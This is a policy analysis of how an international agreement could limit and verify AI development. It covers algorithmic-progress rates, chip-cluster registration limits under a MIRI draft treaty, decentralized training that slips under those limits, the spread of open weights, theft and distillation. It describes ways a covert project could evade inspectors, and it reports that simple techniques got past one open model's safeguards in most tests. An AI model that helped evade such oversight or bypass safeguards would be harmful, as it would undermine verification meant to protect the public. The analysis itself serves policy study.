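*Frontier progress* is how far better methods raise the best achievable capability. *Catch-up progress* is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that a model has already shown. Catch-up progress is easier to measure because it requires only release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. Measuring frontier progress requires estimating how, say, a 2017 method would perform with today's compute. Nobody has trained such a model, so researchers train small ones with the old methods and extrapolate.

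Catch-up is probably the faster of the two, because later developers know that the goal is reachable, often know roughly how the leader reached it, and can train on the leader's outputs.

If an agreement forbids a fixed capability, the catch-up rate matters most, because a covert project's target doesn't change. This rate applies best when some model already has the capability. For example, a project trying to match the best models of 2025 could copy existing examples. Because a project trying to build superintelligence would have no examples to copy, measured catch-up rates probably overstate how fast its compute needs would fall.

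### Measuring the fall

Scher and colleagues take their threefold annual fall in compute requirements from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023. The study covered only pre-training, so it left out the reinforcement learning that has since produced some of the largest gains.

In 2026 an Epoch AI researcher reviewed published estimates of pre-training progress, which ranged from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Some analysts pick a capability level, plot the models that reached it with less and less compute, and measure the slope. Each line passes through only a handful of models, and a few have given absurd results, such as 30,000-fold a year. Others fit a statistical model to all the data at once, which requires assumptions about how compute, time and capability are related. An earlier paper by the researcher assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given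 time, and a critic calculated that dropping this assumption could reduce the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

Developers can also tune models to do well on tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. Even so, the researcher's best guess for progress across all training compute is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

The estimate of about sixtyfold a year comes from fitting the same kind of trend line to models released between March 2023 and September 2025. It uses scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of twelve score levels, it tracks the model that has reached that level with the least compute so far. The median line falls 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by judgment falls 57-fold.

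The higher figure is uncertain. The twelve slopes range from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, and some lines pass through only two or three models. Leaving out Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which critics consider inefficient in their use of compute, cuts the average from 57 to 44, though the median stays at 16. The test questions may have been in newer models' training data. Many newer models also reason at length before they answer, which moves some of the compute from training to use. But even a leading critic of the calculation accepts that threefold is too low for catch-up. The median is more believable than the average, and it lies well inside Epoch AI's interval.

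### Where the gains come from

A tenfold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency is hard to reconcile with how little model designs have changed. GPT-2, released in 2019, and DeepSeek-V3 have fairly similar designs, but they came out almost six years apart, which at tenfold a year implies a gain of about a millionfold. The Epoch AI review suggests two explanations.

Better training data is one reason compute requirements are falling. Developers used to train on raw web text. They now filter it heavily, add text written by other models, and spend billions of dollars on data. A smaller model that learns from a larger one can sometimes nearly match its performance with a few percent of the compute.

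The other explanation is that some methods help more the more compute a developer uses. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a paper from MIT's FutureTech research group, compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM network. To reach the same accuracy, the transformer needed about a sixth of the LSTM's compute at 10^15 operations and a twenty-sixth at 3 × 10^16. Chinchilla, a later correction to how developers divide compute between a model's size and its training data, also helps only at scale. Extrapolated to 10^23 operations, the total gain is more than 20,000-fold. Most of the other methods the group tested gave small gains that did not grow with scale and together came to less than tenfold.

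Much of what looked like a steady flow of inventions may therefore have been a few inventions whose benefits grew as companies bought more chips. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares the efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 with and without the growth in compute. With compute growing, efficiency improved 21,400-fold, doubling about every seven months. With compute held at 10^18 operations, it improved only 155-fold, doubling about every thirteen months, and most of that gain came from the switch to the transformer.

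This helps inspectors, since a covert project with a fixed stock of chips could not get the gains that come from scaling up. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the researchers extrapolated from there to runs 100,000 times larger. They also left out better data and post-training, where much recent progress has occurred. The Epoch AI review notes that capabilities kept improving in the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

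The table applies these rates to the earlier example, in which the forbidden capability at first needs 100 times the compute the hidden chips can supply in a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in compute needed per year | Verification window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, compute held fixed | Pre-training, 2017–2025 | 1.9-fold | 7.2 years |
| Older trend used by Scher and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
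| Epoch AI, best guess | All training | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 2.0 years (6.6 to 1.2) |
| Catch-up, median line | All training, 2023–2025 | 16-fold | 1.7 years |
| Catch-up, weighted average | All training, 2023–2025 | 57-fold | 1.1 years |

### Would progress continue under an agreement?

All these rates come from years when companies were buying chips as fast as they could and publishing many of their methods. If algorithmic progress depends on experiments that need compute, an agreement that limits compute would slow that progress too.

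Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model on this assumption. They start from the *time horizon*, a measure developed by the evaluation group METR of the length of software task that an AI agent can complete half the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute for research and development also grew at a steady rate. They then assume that algorithmic efficiency, A, improves according to a standard economic model of how researchers produce ideas:

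dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

E is the compute spent on experiments, λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly good ideas get harder to find. When E grows steadily, algorithmic progress (the growth rate of A) settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E, so if compute growth halves, algorithmic progress eventually halves too. Under OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028, agents are forecast to reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029.

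If an agreement froze experiment compute, the equation implies that efficiency would keep improving, but more and more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that efficiency has improved about 3.5-fold a year. From that starting speed, a hundredfold gain would take about 14 years if β is 0.5 and about 79 years if β is 1, compared with less than four years if progress did not slow. We can estimate only the ratio of λ to β from past growth rates, so we cannot use them to tell which case is closer to the truth.

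The weak point in Whitfill and colleagues' model is the assumption that only compute for experiments limits research. They tested a different part of the model, the link between training compute and time horizon, which held up fairly well in two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Their data cannot show whether experiments or researchers drove the improvement in algorithms, because both grew together.

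Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* estimates how much compute the original experiments used for 36 pre-training innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A cap of eight H100s, or a cap on total operations equal to GPT-2's training run, would have ruled out only about half of these innovations. The inventors of the transformer used eight chips that were together slower than one H100.

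These figures probably underestimate the compute that research needs. Published papers leave out failed experiments, and many leave out the larger tests that led other developers to adopt a method. The compute used for each innovation has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would take about 10^24 operations, which is the MIRI draft's limit for a training run.

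Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, argue that hardware limits cannot stop progress because some methods help at any scale. They trained small language models with and without several known techniques. Those they call compute-independent together gave a gain of up to 3.5-fold, while compute-dependent ones made the smallest models worse. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* discusses the same research and gives the example of multi-query attention, which saves memory and mainly helps large models. Layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a stable range, helps models of all sizes.

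A 3.5-fold gain is a little more than one year of progress at the old trend of threefold a year, and researchers took several years to find the methods behind it. The experiments show that progress would continue under a compute limit, but they give little reason to expect a rate near tenfold a year.

Small experiments can also fail to reveal which ideas matter. By the estimates that Forethought reviews, the Chinchilla correction makes almost no difference at 10^20 operations but gives a gain of tenfold or more at the scale of leading models. A researcher limited to 10^20 operations could have had the idea and seen no reason to keep it. A covert project with 100,000 H100e could run tests large enough to avoid this problem, though it would have to divert chips from training.

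AI systems now do a growing share of the research at leading companies, so algorithms could keep improving even if experiment compute were frozen. Whitfill and colleagues outline a version of their model that includes researchers as well as compute. If the two matter equally, λ equals β, and AI doubles the research workforce every year while experiment compute stays frozen, efficiency would improve about 1.4-fold a year, and a hundredfold gain would take about 13 years. That is much slower than today's pace, but fast enough to matter to an agreement meant to last for decades. AI researchers also run on chips, so a covert project would have to divide its stock three ways.

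The extreme possibility is a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems find better AI methods, those methods produce better AI researchers, and progress accelerates without new chips. According to the Epoch AI review, estimates of how much progress extra research effort produces fall on both sides of the threshold for an explosion. Faster software progress makes an explosion more likely and methods that work only at larger scales make it less likely, but the review does not settle the net effect. If an explosion is possible, the smooth annual rates in the table are a poor guide to how long an agreement would last once a covert project had AI that could do research.

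### MIRI's answer: banning research

A treaty could respond to better methods by lowering its thresholds, as the MIRI draft allows. The head of the draft's technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. Inspectors would monitor medium-sized training runs and learn from them how fast methods were improving.

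Thresholds can fall only so far before enforcing them requires registering ever smaller clusters. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, then after four years a training run of 1.2 × 10^22 operations would achieve what takes 10^24 operations at the start. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the draft leaves unregistered, could complete that run in about nine days. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the same would be true after about two years.

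This is one reason the MIRI draft also bans research. Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps as well as the steady trend. The transformer alone cut compute needs by about 7.2-fold, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress, and the next such jump might come with little warning. They also worry that a different approach to AI might need far less compute, in which case inspectors would be monitoring the wrong thing.

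The ban would cover methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training outside monitored facilities, and better AI chips and chipmaking. It would still allow work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis. States would also have to stop people from publishing, teaching or funding banned work. This may be the most effective part, because a covert project would otherwise get most new methods from published research without having to develop them itself.

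Verifying the ban depends on how many people inspectors would need to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that hundreds of people are critical to leading models and that the top companies have about 5,000 technical staff. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have some basic training in the field. Inspectors could realistically monitor the first two groups through interviews, employment records and auditors placed inside former AI laboratories. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work, as an international center set up in 1994 did for Soviet weapons scientists.

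Monitoring training runs would also provide some evidence, since an unapproved method in the code would suggest that someone had done illegal research, but a covert project would not submit its code. Scher and colleagues accept that inspectors could miss a few researchers working on a new approach with ordinary computers. *Why a research ban?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book by two MIRI leaders, acknowledges that no law can stop scientists from thinking about better methods. The ban would probably work best against open research and worst against a determined state, the opponent negotiators worry about most.

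Forethought questions whether the ban is as necessary as MIRI thinks. If most past gains came from scaling up, a hard cap on training runs would prevent much of the progress by itself. This argument works well for researchers who obey the cap, but it is weaker for a covert project that can perform 10^27 operations in a year, a thousand times the cap, and could test at full scale any promising idea published before the ban.

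The ban also becomes harder to enforce once AI systems can do the research. In 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to advance superintelligence much, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Now that AI does some of the work at leading companies, inspectors would also have to check what existing models are being used for on declared chips. Scher and colleagues consider this much harder than checking whether someone is training a new model.

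### Plan A's answer: more chips, fewer new methods

Plan A would let compute grow but hold back changes in method, partly because a covert project can copy a published method but not a data center. Growth through compute may also be safer, because companies could run very large models that reason in readable text instead of smaller ones that reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people cannot read.

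*Total research transparency would be nice* describes how open research under Plan A would help the two sides decide what to hold back. Each would see all of the other's AI research, discuss anything that worried it and perhaps agree to a ban. This openness makes secret research inside declared laboratories harder, but it also gives covert projects every published idea, including methods that the governments have forbidden companies to use.

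In the online discussion of the scenario, a critic called for penalties on researchers who spread new methods. The AI Futures Project argued that Plan A does make serious efforts to slow algorithmic progress, and that limiting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Secrecy would also not solve the hardest problem, which is that either government could secretly use a dangerous method itself. If American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn any such method.

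Another problem, raised by Forethought, is that Plan A could make the algorithmic discoveries it tries to suppress more obvious. It would increase the largest training runs from about 10^26 operations to 10^32 by 2035. If important methods show their value only at large scale, each increase would make new ones easier to notice, just as even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale.

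Tom Davidson makes the best-known objection in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The "dry tinder" is the computing power and unused methods that would accumulate during the deal. Davidson calculates from the scenario's own figures that total compute would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would run 25 times faster than without the deal, and if it collapsed in 2040, about 600 times faster. A process that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

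Inspectors in 2040 could therefore be as good as those in 2030 and still catch a violation too late for other states to respond. The danger would also come from declared chips, so finding every hidden data center would not remove it.

One reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some research steps take a fixed amount of time no matter how many chips are used. If an experiment takes a week, nobody can finish a year of such experiments in a day. The speedup is therefore probably well below 600-fold, though even a much smaller speedup would leave inspectors only weeks to act.

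Plan A's main answer is *mutually assured compute destruction*, which combines its remote switches with the location of data centers. The United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. If either side broke the deal, the other could destroy the violator's data centers and withhold the encrypted messages that the violator's chips need to keep working.

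Davidson doubts that the threat would work. Detection might take days, and by then the cheat could have copied its new models elsewhere, disabled the shutdown mechanism and sent troops to guard the data centers. The deeper problem is that the other government might not carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation, which stops nuclear powers from attacking each other, would here stop the victim from enforcing the deal, because destroying the cheat's data centers would mean losing its own. It might also have to destroy chip factories and automated industry to stop the cheat from rebuilding. China would have a further reason to hesitate, since Davidson estimates that its total compute, including stored chips that neither side could easily destroy, would fall from about half of America's to a tenth.

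Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy. It is hard to imagine either government accepting that risk.

Davidson would rather first stop the growth of computing power and let methods improve slowly. One of the scenario's writers agrees that limits on compute would be easier to enforce than limits on algorithms, which fits the evidence that inspectors can count chips far better than they can monitor ideas. The drawback is that covert projects would benefit more, because better methods leak and a hidden stock of 100,000 H100e would be a larger share of a smaller world total. To counter this, Davidson proposes better security and methods that work only at large scale or on special hardware that covert projects lack.

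Changing course would be easier from this starting point. Governments that had limited chips could build more if they found they could detect and punish cheating quickly. Governments that had followed Plan A and found they could not detect and punish cheating quickly would have to persuade owners to destroy data centers and factories that much of their economies depended on by then.

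## Training on small clusters and consumer devices

Any agreement that counts chips has to leave the smallest groups of chips unregistered, because inspectors could not visit every office, university and home with a fast computer. But these small groups can still train AI, and they can do more as methods improve.

### MIRI's 16-chip limit

The MIRI draft requires governments to register every *covered chip cluster*, meaning any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100e of computing power. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines can carry more than 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) in total, or if someone has networked them to work on the same job. Two standard servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit, so adding a third in the same building would exceed it.

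Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 H100s as a compromise. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few hobbyists own them. A cluster of that size needs about a week to reach the draft treaty's reporting threshold and two years to reach its ceiling. A lower limit would be safer, but they already expect clusters just above 16 to be difficult to find. They still think the treaty's technical body might have to cut the limit to eight.

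Better training methods would push the limit down much further. To maintain a two-year barrier to the same capability, the limit would have to fall as fast as the compute needed to reach it.

| Years after the start | Limit if need falls threefold a year | Limit if need falls tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 H100e | 16 H100e |
| 1 | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.016 |

Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has about a third of an H100's rated speed. With threefold progress a year, the limit would drop below one of these cards after about three and a half years, and with tenfold progress a year, in less than two. If MIRI's research ban held progress to 20% a year, the limit would take about 21 years to drop that far. The safety margin in the draft's ceiling would let governments put off lowering the limit for a while. Even so, Scher and colleagues expect that with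 threefold progress a year, any "non-draconian" verification system would last only a few years.

Cheaper hardware causes a different problem. The limit measures computing power, not the number of chips, so it still covers clusters built from fewer, faster chips. But if the price of computing power keeps falling 30% a year, the $500,000 cluster would cost about $84,000 after five years and $14,000 after ten. Many more people could then exceed the limit without bad intent, and inspectors would have many more clusters to register. The draft's ban on designing better chips should slow the fall in price.

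### Why slow links and small memory matter

The limit also depends on small clusters not being able to work together easily. The draft forbids this by counting chips networked for one job as a single cluster, wherever they are. But an inspector who found one of these clusters would see a lawful number of chips, and its owner could deny any connection to the others. Scher and colleagues therefore relied partly on ordinary connections being slow. Their 25 Gbit/s figure is faster than almost any home connection but much slower than the links inside an AI data center.

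Training needs fast links because all the chips are adjusting the same weights. In the simplest arrangement, every site has a full copy of the model, trains it on a different batch of data, and exchanges corrections with the other sites before the next batch. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long this would take for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion weights). Over a typical home connection, which uploads about 60 megabits per second, each exchange would take about eight days. The run needs about 235,000 exchanges, so it would last more than 5,000 years. At 25 gigabits per second, each exchange would take about half an hour and the whole run about 13 years.

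Researchers have since found that sites can exchange much less data by processing hundreds of batches between exchanges and compressing what they send. Epoch AI describes a combination of such methods that cuts the traffic a hundredfold, which would reduce those 13 years to about seven weeks. Limiting link speed therefore offers much weaker protection than the simplest arrangement suggests.

These methods waste some computing power because copies of a model that train separately drift apart, and combining them loses part of the work. In experiments that Epoch AI cites, going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the compute. If the loss kept growing at that rate, a run across 10,000 sites would need about six times as many operations as one in a single data center. At threefold annual progress, better methods would make up for that in about 20 months.

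Memory is the other constraint. DeepSeek-V3's weights take up about 1,340 gigabytes at 16 bits each, slightly more than sixteen H100s can hold, and training needs several times that much memory. Sites can split a model so that each stores only part of it, but they then have to exchange intermediate results over the slow links between them throughout the run.

### The gap in MIRI's definition

A MIRI researcher built a simulator to test whether training across a network of small sites could get around the draft agreement. It uses published experiments to predict how well the same methods would work at larger scales. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a summary from April, concludes that such training was feasible and that the definition of a covered cluster left a loophole.

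To fix this, MIRI added a second limit. A cluster now also needs registration if its chips have more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory in total, which is what sixteen H100s have. The original definition considered only speed, and some newer chips have much more memory for the same speed. An H200, for example, is about as fast as an H100 but has 141 GB of memory instead of 80. A cluster of sixteen H200s would not have needed registration under the old definition, but the new one lowers the limit to nine.

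MIRI estimated in April that the memory limit would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered clusters and require five times as many sites. Both numbers depend on extrapolation, since nobody has attempted such a run.

The extra sites probably matter more than the extra cost. If doubling the cost halves the compute a project can afford, it delays the project by less than eight months, the same as halving the hidden stock did in the earlier example. But dividing 100,000 hidden H100e into clusters of 16 takes 6,250 sites, and five times as many sites would be about 31,000. Technicians would have to set up and maintain every site, and any technician could become an informant.

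### The largest decentralized runs

Nobody has trained a leading model over the ordinary internet. According to Epoch AI, the largest decentralized training runs, which connect computers over the internet, had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations by December 2025. That is about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. The compute used in decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while the compute used in frontier runs had recently grown about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen before 2030, mainly because volunteers and small companies are unlikely to gather enough hardware.

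Two runs in 2026 suggest that the methods work. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights, trained over ordinary internet connections by participants who could join and leave without permission. On standard tests it was broadly competitive with similarly sized models trained in conventional data centers. In *Agora* (2026), the company Pluralis Research reports training a model with 8.6 billion weights in 40 days on the machines of 330 contributors, most of them using consumer graphics cards. The run got 63% as much training from each unit of computing power as a conventional H100 cluster.

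The *Agora* run was small. Its figures imply that the contributors' chips had a combined rated speed of about 40 H100e and performed roughly 2.6 × 10^22 operations. At that pace, reaching the MIRI ceiling would have taken about four years. But 40 H100e is two and a half times MIRI's registration limit, and the average contributor had only about an eighth of one H100e, so inspectors checking any one home would have found nothing to register.

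These runs are more relevant to a halt than a comparison with the frontier suggests. A run of 6 × 10^23 operations is a thousandth the size of a frontier run but already 60% of the MIRI ceiling. Epoch AI calculates that Folding@home, a protein-simulation project and the largest volunteer computing project to date, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days at its peak speed. That is twenty times the ceiling, though the calculation ignores the losses from coordinating so many machines.

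Volunteer projects recruit in public, so inspectors could easily find one, and a government could order it to stop. A secret network could not recruit publicly. The MIRI draft also restricts research on decentralized training, but the methods behind both 2026 runs are already public.

Training split between a few very large sites is less of a problem for registration. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across about a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, each of which would be far above any registration limit. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out that AI companies keep pushing for giant data centers even though power for them is hard to secure, which suggests splitting a run is costly even for companies that can pay for private fiber.

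### Phones and home computers

A covert project could in theory train on ordinary devices instead of AI chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take about 5 to 10% of the phones and computers in the world today. That would be hundreds of millions of devices. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, can just about imagine the Chinese government enlisting that many, but not in secret.

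The danger would grow if people owned far more hardware. Under Plan A, governments would therefore act if production of consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its current level. They could adopt *cap-and-trade*, issuing a fixed number of production permits that manufacturers can buy and sell, or have consumer chips redesigned so that they cannot train AI. If they did both, the cap would apply only to chips of the old design. Alexander expects production to reach that level in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, or sooner if advanced AI causes an economic boom.

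The trigger depends only on hardware, probably the slower of the two trends. Doubling the number of devices halves the share of the world's devices that a project needs, while one year of threefold progress in methods cuts that share by two thirds. At that rate, the 5 to 10% needed for a model as capable as today's best would fall to about 0.6 to 1.1% after two years and to about 0.1% after four. That is still millions of devices, but a trigger based on production alone could come too late.

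This matters less for Plan A than it would for a halt. Plan A's ceiling rises, so a secret copy of a 2026 model would soon be well behind what companies could legally build. Under a halt, the same copy might be what the agreement exists to prevent. The MIRI draft has no production trigger, but the treaty's technical body could restrict research into consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently.

### The surveillance objection

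Critics of Plan A said that tracking chips would lead to an "Orwellian dystopia". Sastry and colleagues, who favor governing AI through compute, also warn that badly designed rules could harm privacy and concentrate power.

Alexander replies that Plan A mostly regulates factories, large buyers and data centers. He compares it to American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax, under which manufacturers and pharmacies must register and accept inspections. The rules annoy doctors and patients but have not turned the country into a police state. He thinks chip rules would be easier to enforce because there are fewer factories. His rough guess is that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden.

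He also argues that people already accept more intrusive monitoring. Banks watch ordinary payments, and OpenAI staff review some alarming ChatGPT conversations and debate whether to call the police. Plan A would reduce surveillance in one respect, by barring consumer AI services from keeping records of what users type.

This is a good answer for data-center chips, because an H100 costs about $40,000, few individuals own one, and governments would not have to search homes to find out who does. It is less convincing for consumer hardware. Some Astral Codex Ten readers were less worried about losing their laptops than about chips that refuse to run certain programs. One builds home computers from old server parts and expects today's data-center chips to become affordable eventually. Alexander presents the chip redesign as the end of the restrictions, but for these readers it would be a permanent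 restriction.

Another reader doubted that anyone could design such a chip, because AI and computer graphics both use the same kind of arithmetic. Others replied that AI chips are specialized enough to distinguish from graphics chips, and that laws often set arbitrary limits. The gaming card provides evidence for both views. It has a third of an H100's speed but less than a third of its memory, and it lacks the fast links that join data-center chips. Regulators could therefore restrict memory and links without making games much slower. But manufacturers would design chips just below the new limits, and regulators would have to keep revising the limits.

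Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from others. Their draft avoids the issue by measuring a cluster's total computing power, whatever its chips were made for. This works with a limit of 16 H100e. If governments had to lower the limit to the power of a single gaming card, they would have to register millions of households, and Alexander's comparison with pharmacies would no longer apply.

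Restricting research could require more surveillance than restricting chips. Alongside Plan A, the AI Futures Project describes a "Plan S", a nearly complete pause in which a ban and a strong taboo make AI research at least ten times slower. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favorable review, objects that slowing research that much would take "fairly massive and intrusive AI-assisted surveillance", partly because the line between permitted and forbidden work would be fuzzy. More advanced AI would be better at enforcing the ban, but a slowdown that waited for it could come too late. The reviewer therefore expects only a modest period in which the slowdown would be both enforceable and early enough, and thinks governments would find it hard to time.

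## The spread of capable model weights

Model weights are much harder to control than chips because they are a file. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). At eight bits each, they would fit on one hard drive, and copying them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take just over six hours. Copying leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the copy.

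A capable model can spread because its developer publishes the weights, someone steals them, or a rival trains its own model on the original's answers. In the earlier example, a single copy of the weights immediately closed the verification window, and nobody could take the copy back.

### How far open models lag behind

Moonshot and several other companies publish the weights of their best models. Researchers measure how far these open models trail closed ones by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's test score. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many tests. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses a similar index and measures the lag from the day the closed model went on sale. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete.

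Others have measured hacking ability separately. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had models attack simulated company networks. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a hacking version of Epoch AI's index.

| Source | What it compares | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
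| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, American models only | 6 months (Amazon Ergo) |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These figures probably understate the lag. *How far behind are open models* found a gap of 8 to 10 months on tests with secret questions, compared with 4 to 6 months on public tests, which developers can tune their models to. Companies also have stronger models that they have not released.

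Measuring the lag in months can also obscure a large difference in ability. When AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3's hacking skills in July, it scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). That difference did not last long. The next Kimi model, whose weights came out in November, matched a closed Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks (AISI, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*).

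An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, shows how little time a lag of this size provides. In April 2026 the company gave access only to selected partners, because the model could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. The partners used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Within about five months, the Chinese company Z.ai had published GLM-5.3, which has similar strengths. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI got similar results with earlier open models.

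Open models lag behind closed ones because the closed models keep improving. If an agreement froze the closed models but let other developers continue, open models would probably catch up within a year.

### Theft

No theft of a leading company's best weights is publicly known. In 2023 Meta shared its first Llama model with approved researchers, and someone posted it online about a week later. In early 2024 an employee of one of the French company Mistral's customers leaked an older Mistral model. A hacker got into OpenAI's staff forum in 2023 but reportedly did not reach the systems that hold its models.

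This record is weak evidence that nothing worse has happened, because a state that stole weights would have no reason to announce it. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's CSET, told a US congressional commission that China's reasons for stealing AI are growing. His *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026) points out that Beijing could not buy access to Mythos Preview, so it would have to steal the model to find out what it does. Another reason is that the AI companies have lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws. On the other hand, Chinese companies mostly compete by offering cheap models that are good enough, and Beijing distrusts foreign models because their developers might have tampered with them.

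### Distillation

*Distillation* is training one model on the outputs of another, which takes many queries but no access to the original weights. Lohn notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have all accused Chinese developers of distilling their models. Anthropic gave the most detailed account in February 2026, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

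Training on that much text takes very little compute. Suppose each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, for a total of 32 billion. Training takes about six operations per token for each weight in use, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 uses about 32 billion of its weights at a time. One pass through the text would therefore take about 6 × 10^21 operations. Epoch AI estimates that K2.5's full training took 5.8 × 10^24, roughly a thousand times as many. The MIRI draft would not require a report for a training run as small as this pass.

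A distiller still needs a strong model of its own to start from. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) accepts that Chinese companies need a minimum amount of compute to distill effectively, and gives this as one reason for stricter export controls. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the open models' progress comes from distillation rather than the companies' own research.

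Lohn is uncertain whether distillation breaks American laws on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage. A Senate bill introduced in April 2026 would help make it explicitly illegal, though he doubts the bill is strong enough.

Distillation would be a particular problem under Plan A because companies would keep selling access to models near the permitted ceiling, and a covert project could open accounts like any other customer. Companies catch distillers partly by comparing questions across many accounts, which would be harder under Plan A's rule against keeping records of consumer conversations.

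### The compute that weights save

DeepSeek has published the chip time for both stages of training its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. It first trained DeepSeek-V3, then turned it into R1 using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Both stages ran on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips.

| | Training V3 | Turning V3 into R1 |
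|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 2.79 million | 147,000 |
| Chips used | 2,048 | 512 |
| Duration | 57 days | About 12 days |
| Operations | 3 × 10^24 | About 1.6 × 10^23 |
| Time on 16 H100s | About 6 years | About 4 months |

The second stage took about 5% as many chip-hours as the first. The operations figure for R1 assumes that its chips worked as efficiently as V3's, so the true number is probably lower. The chip-hour count excludes failed experiments, and this stage has taken a larger share of the compute for later models. Epoch AI's total for R1's May 2025 update, 4 × 10^24 operations, implies a figure above 5%.

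If the covert project in the earlier example stole weights that left only 5% of the work to do, its wait would fall from 4.2 years to about 1.5.

Further training can improve a model a good deal. On Epoch AI's index, GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 in April 2026, compared with 146.6 for GLM-5 eight weeks earlier, though the margins of error overlap. Iozzo's *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* reports that the two have the same base model and that GLM-5.1 matched Anthropic's Opus model at finding software bugs. Nobody knows how far further training can take a model. A project aiming for superintelligence might get only part of the way with stolen weights before it needed a new, larger model.

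### Running the model still takes chips

Running a model requires loading its weights onto chips. Even compressed to four bits each, Kimi K3's weights take up 1,400 gigabytes, or the memory of about 18 H100s. That is just over the 1,280 gigabytes at which MIRI's revised definition would require registration.

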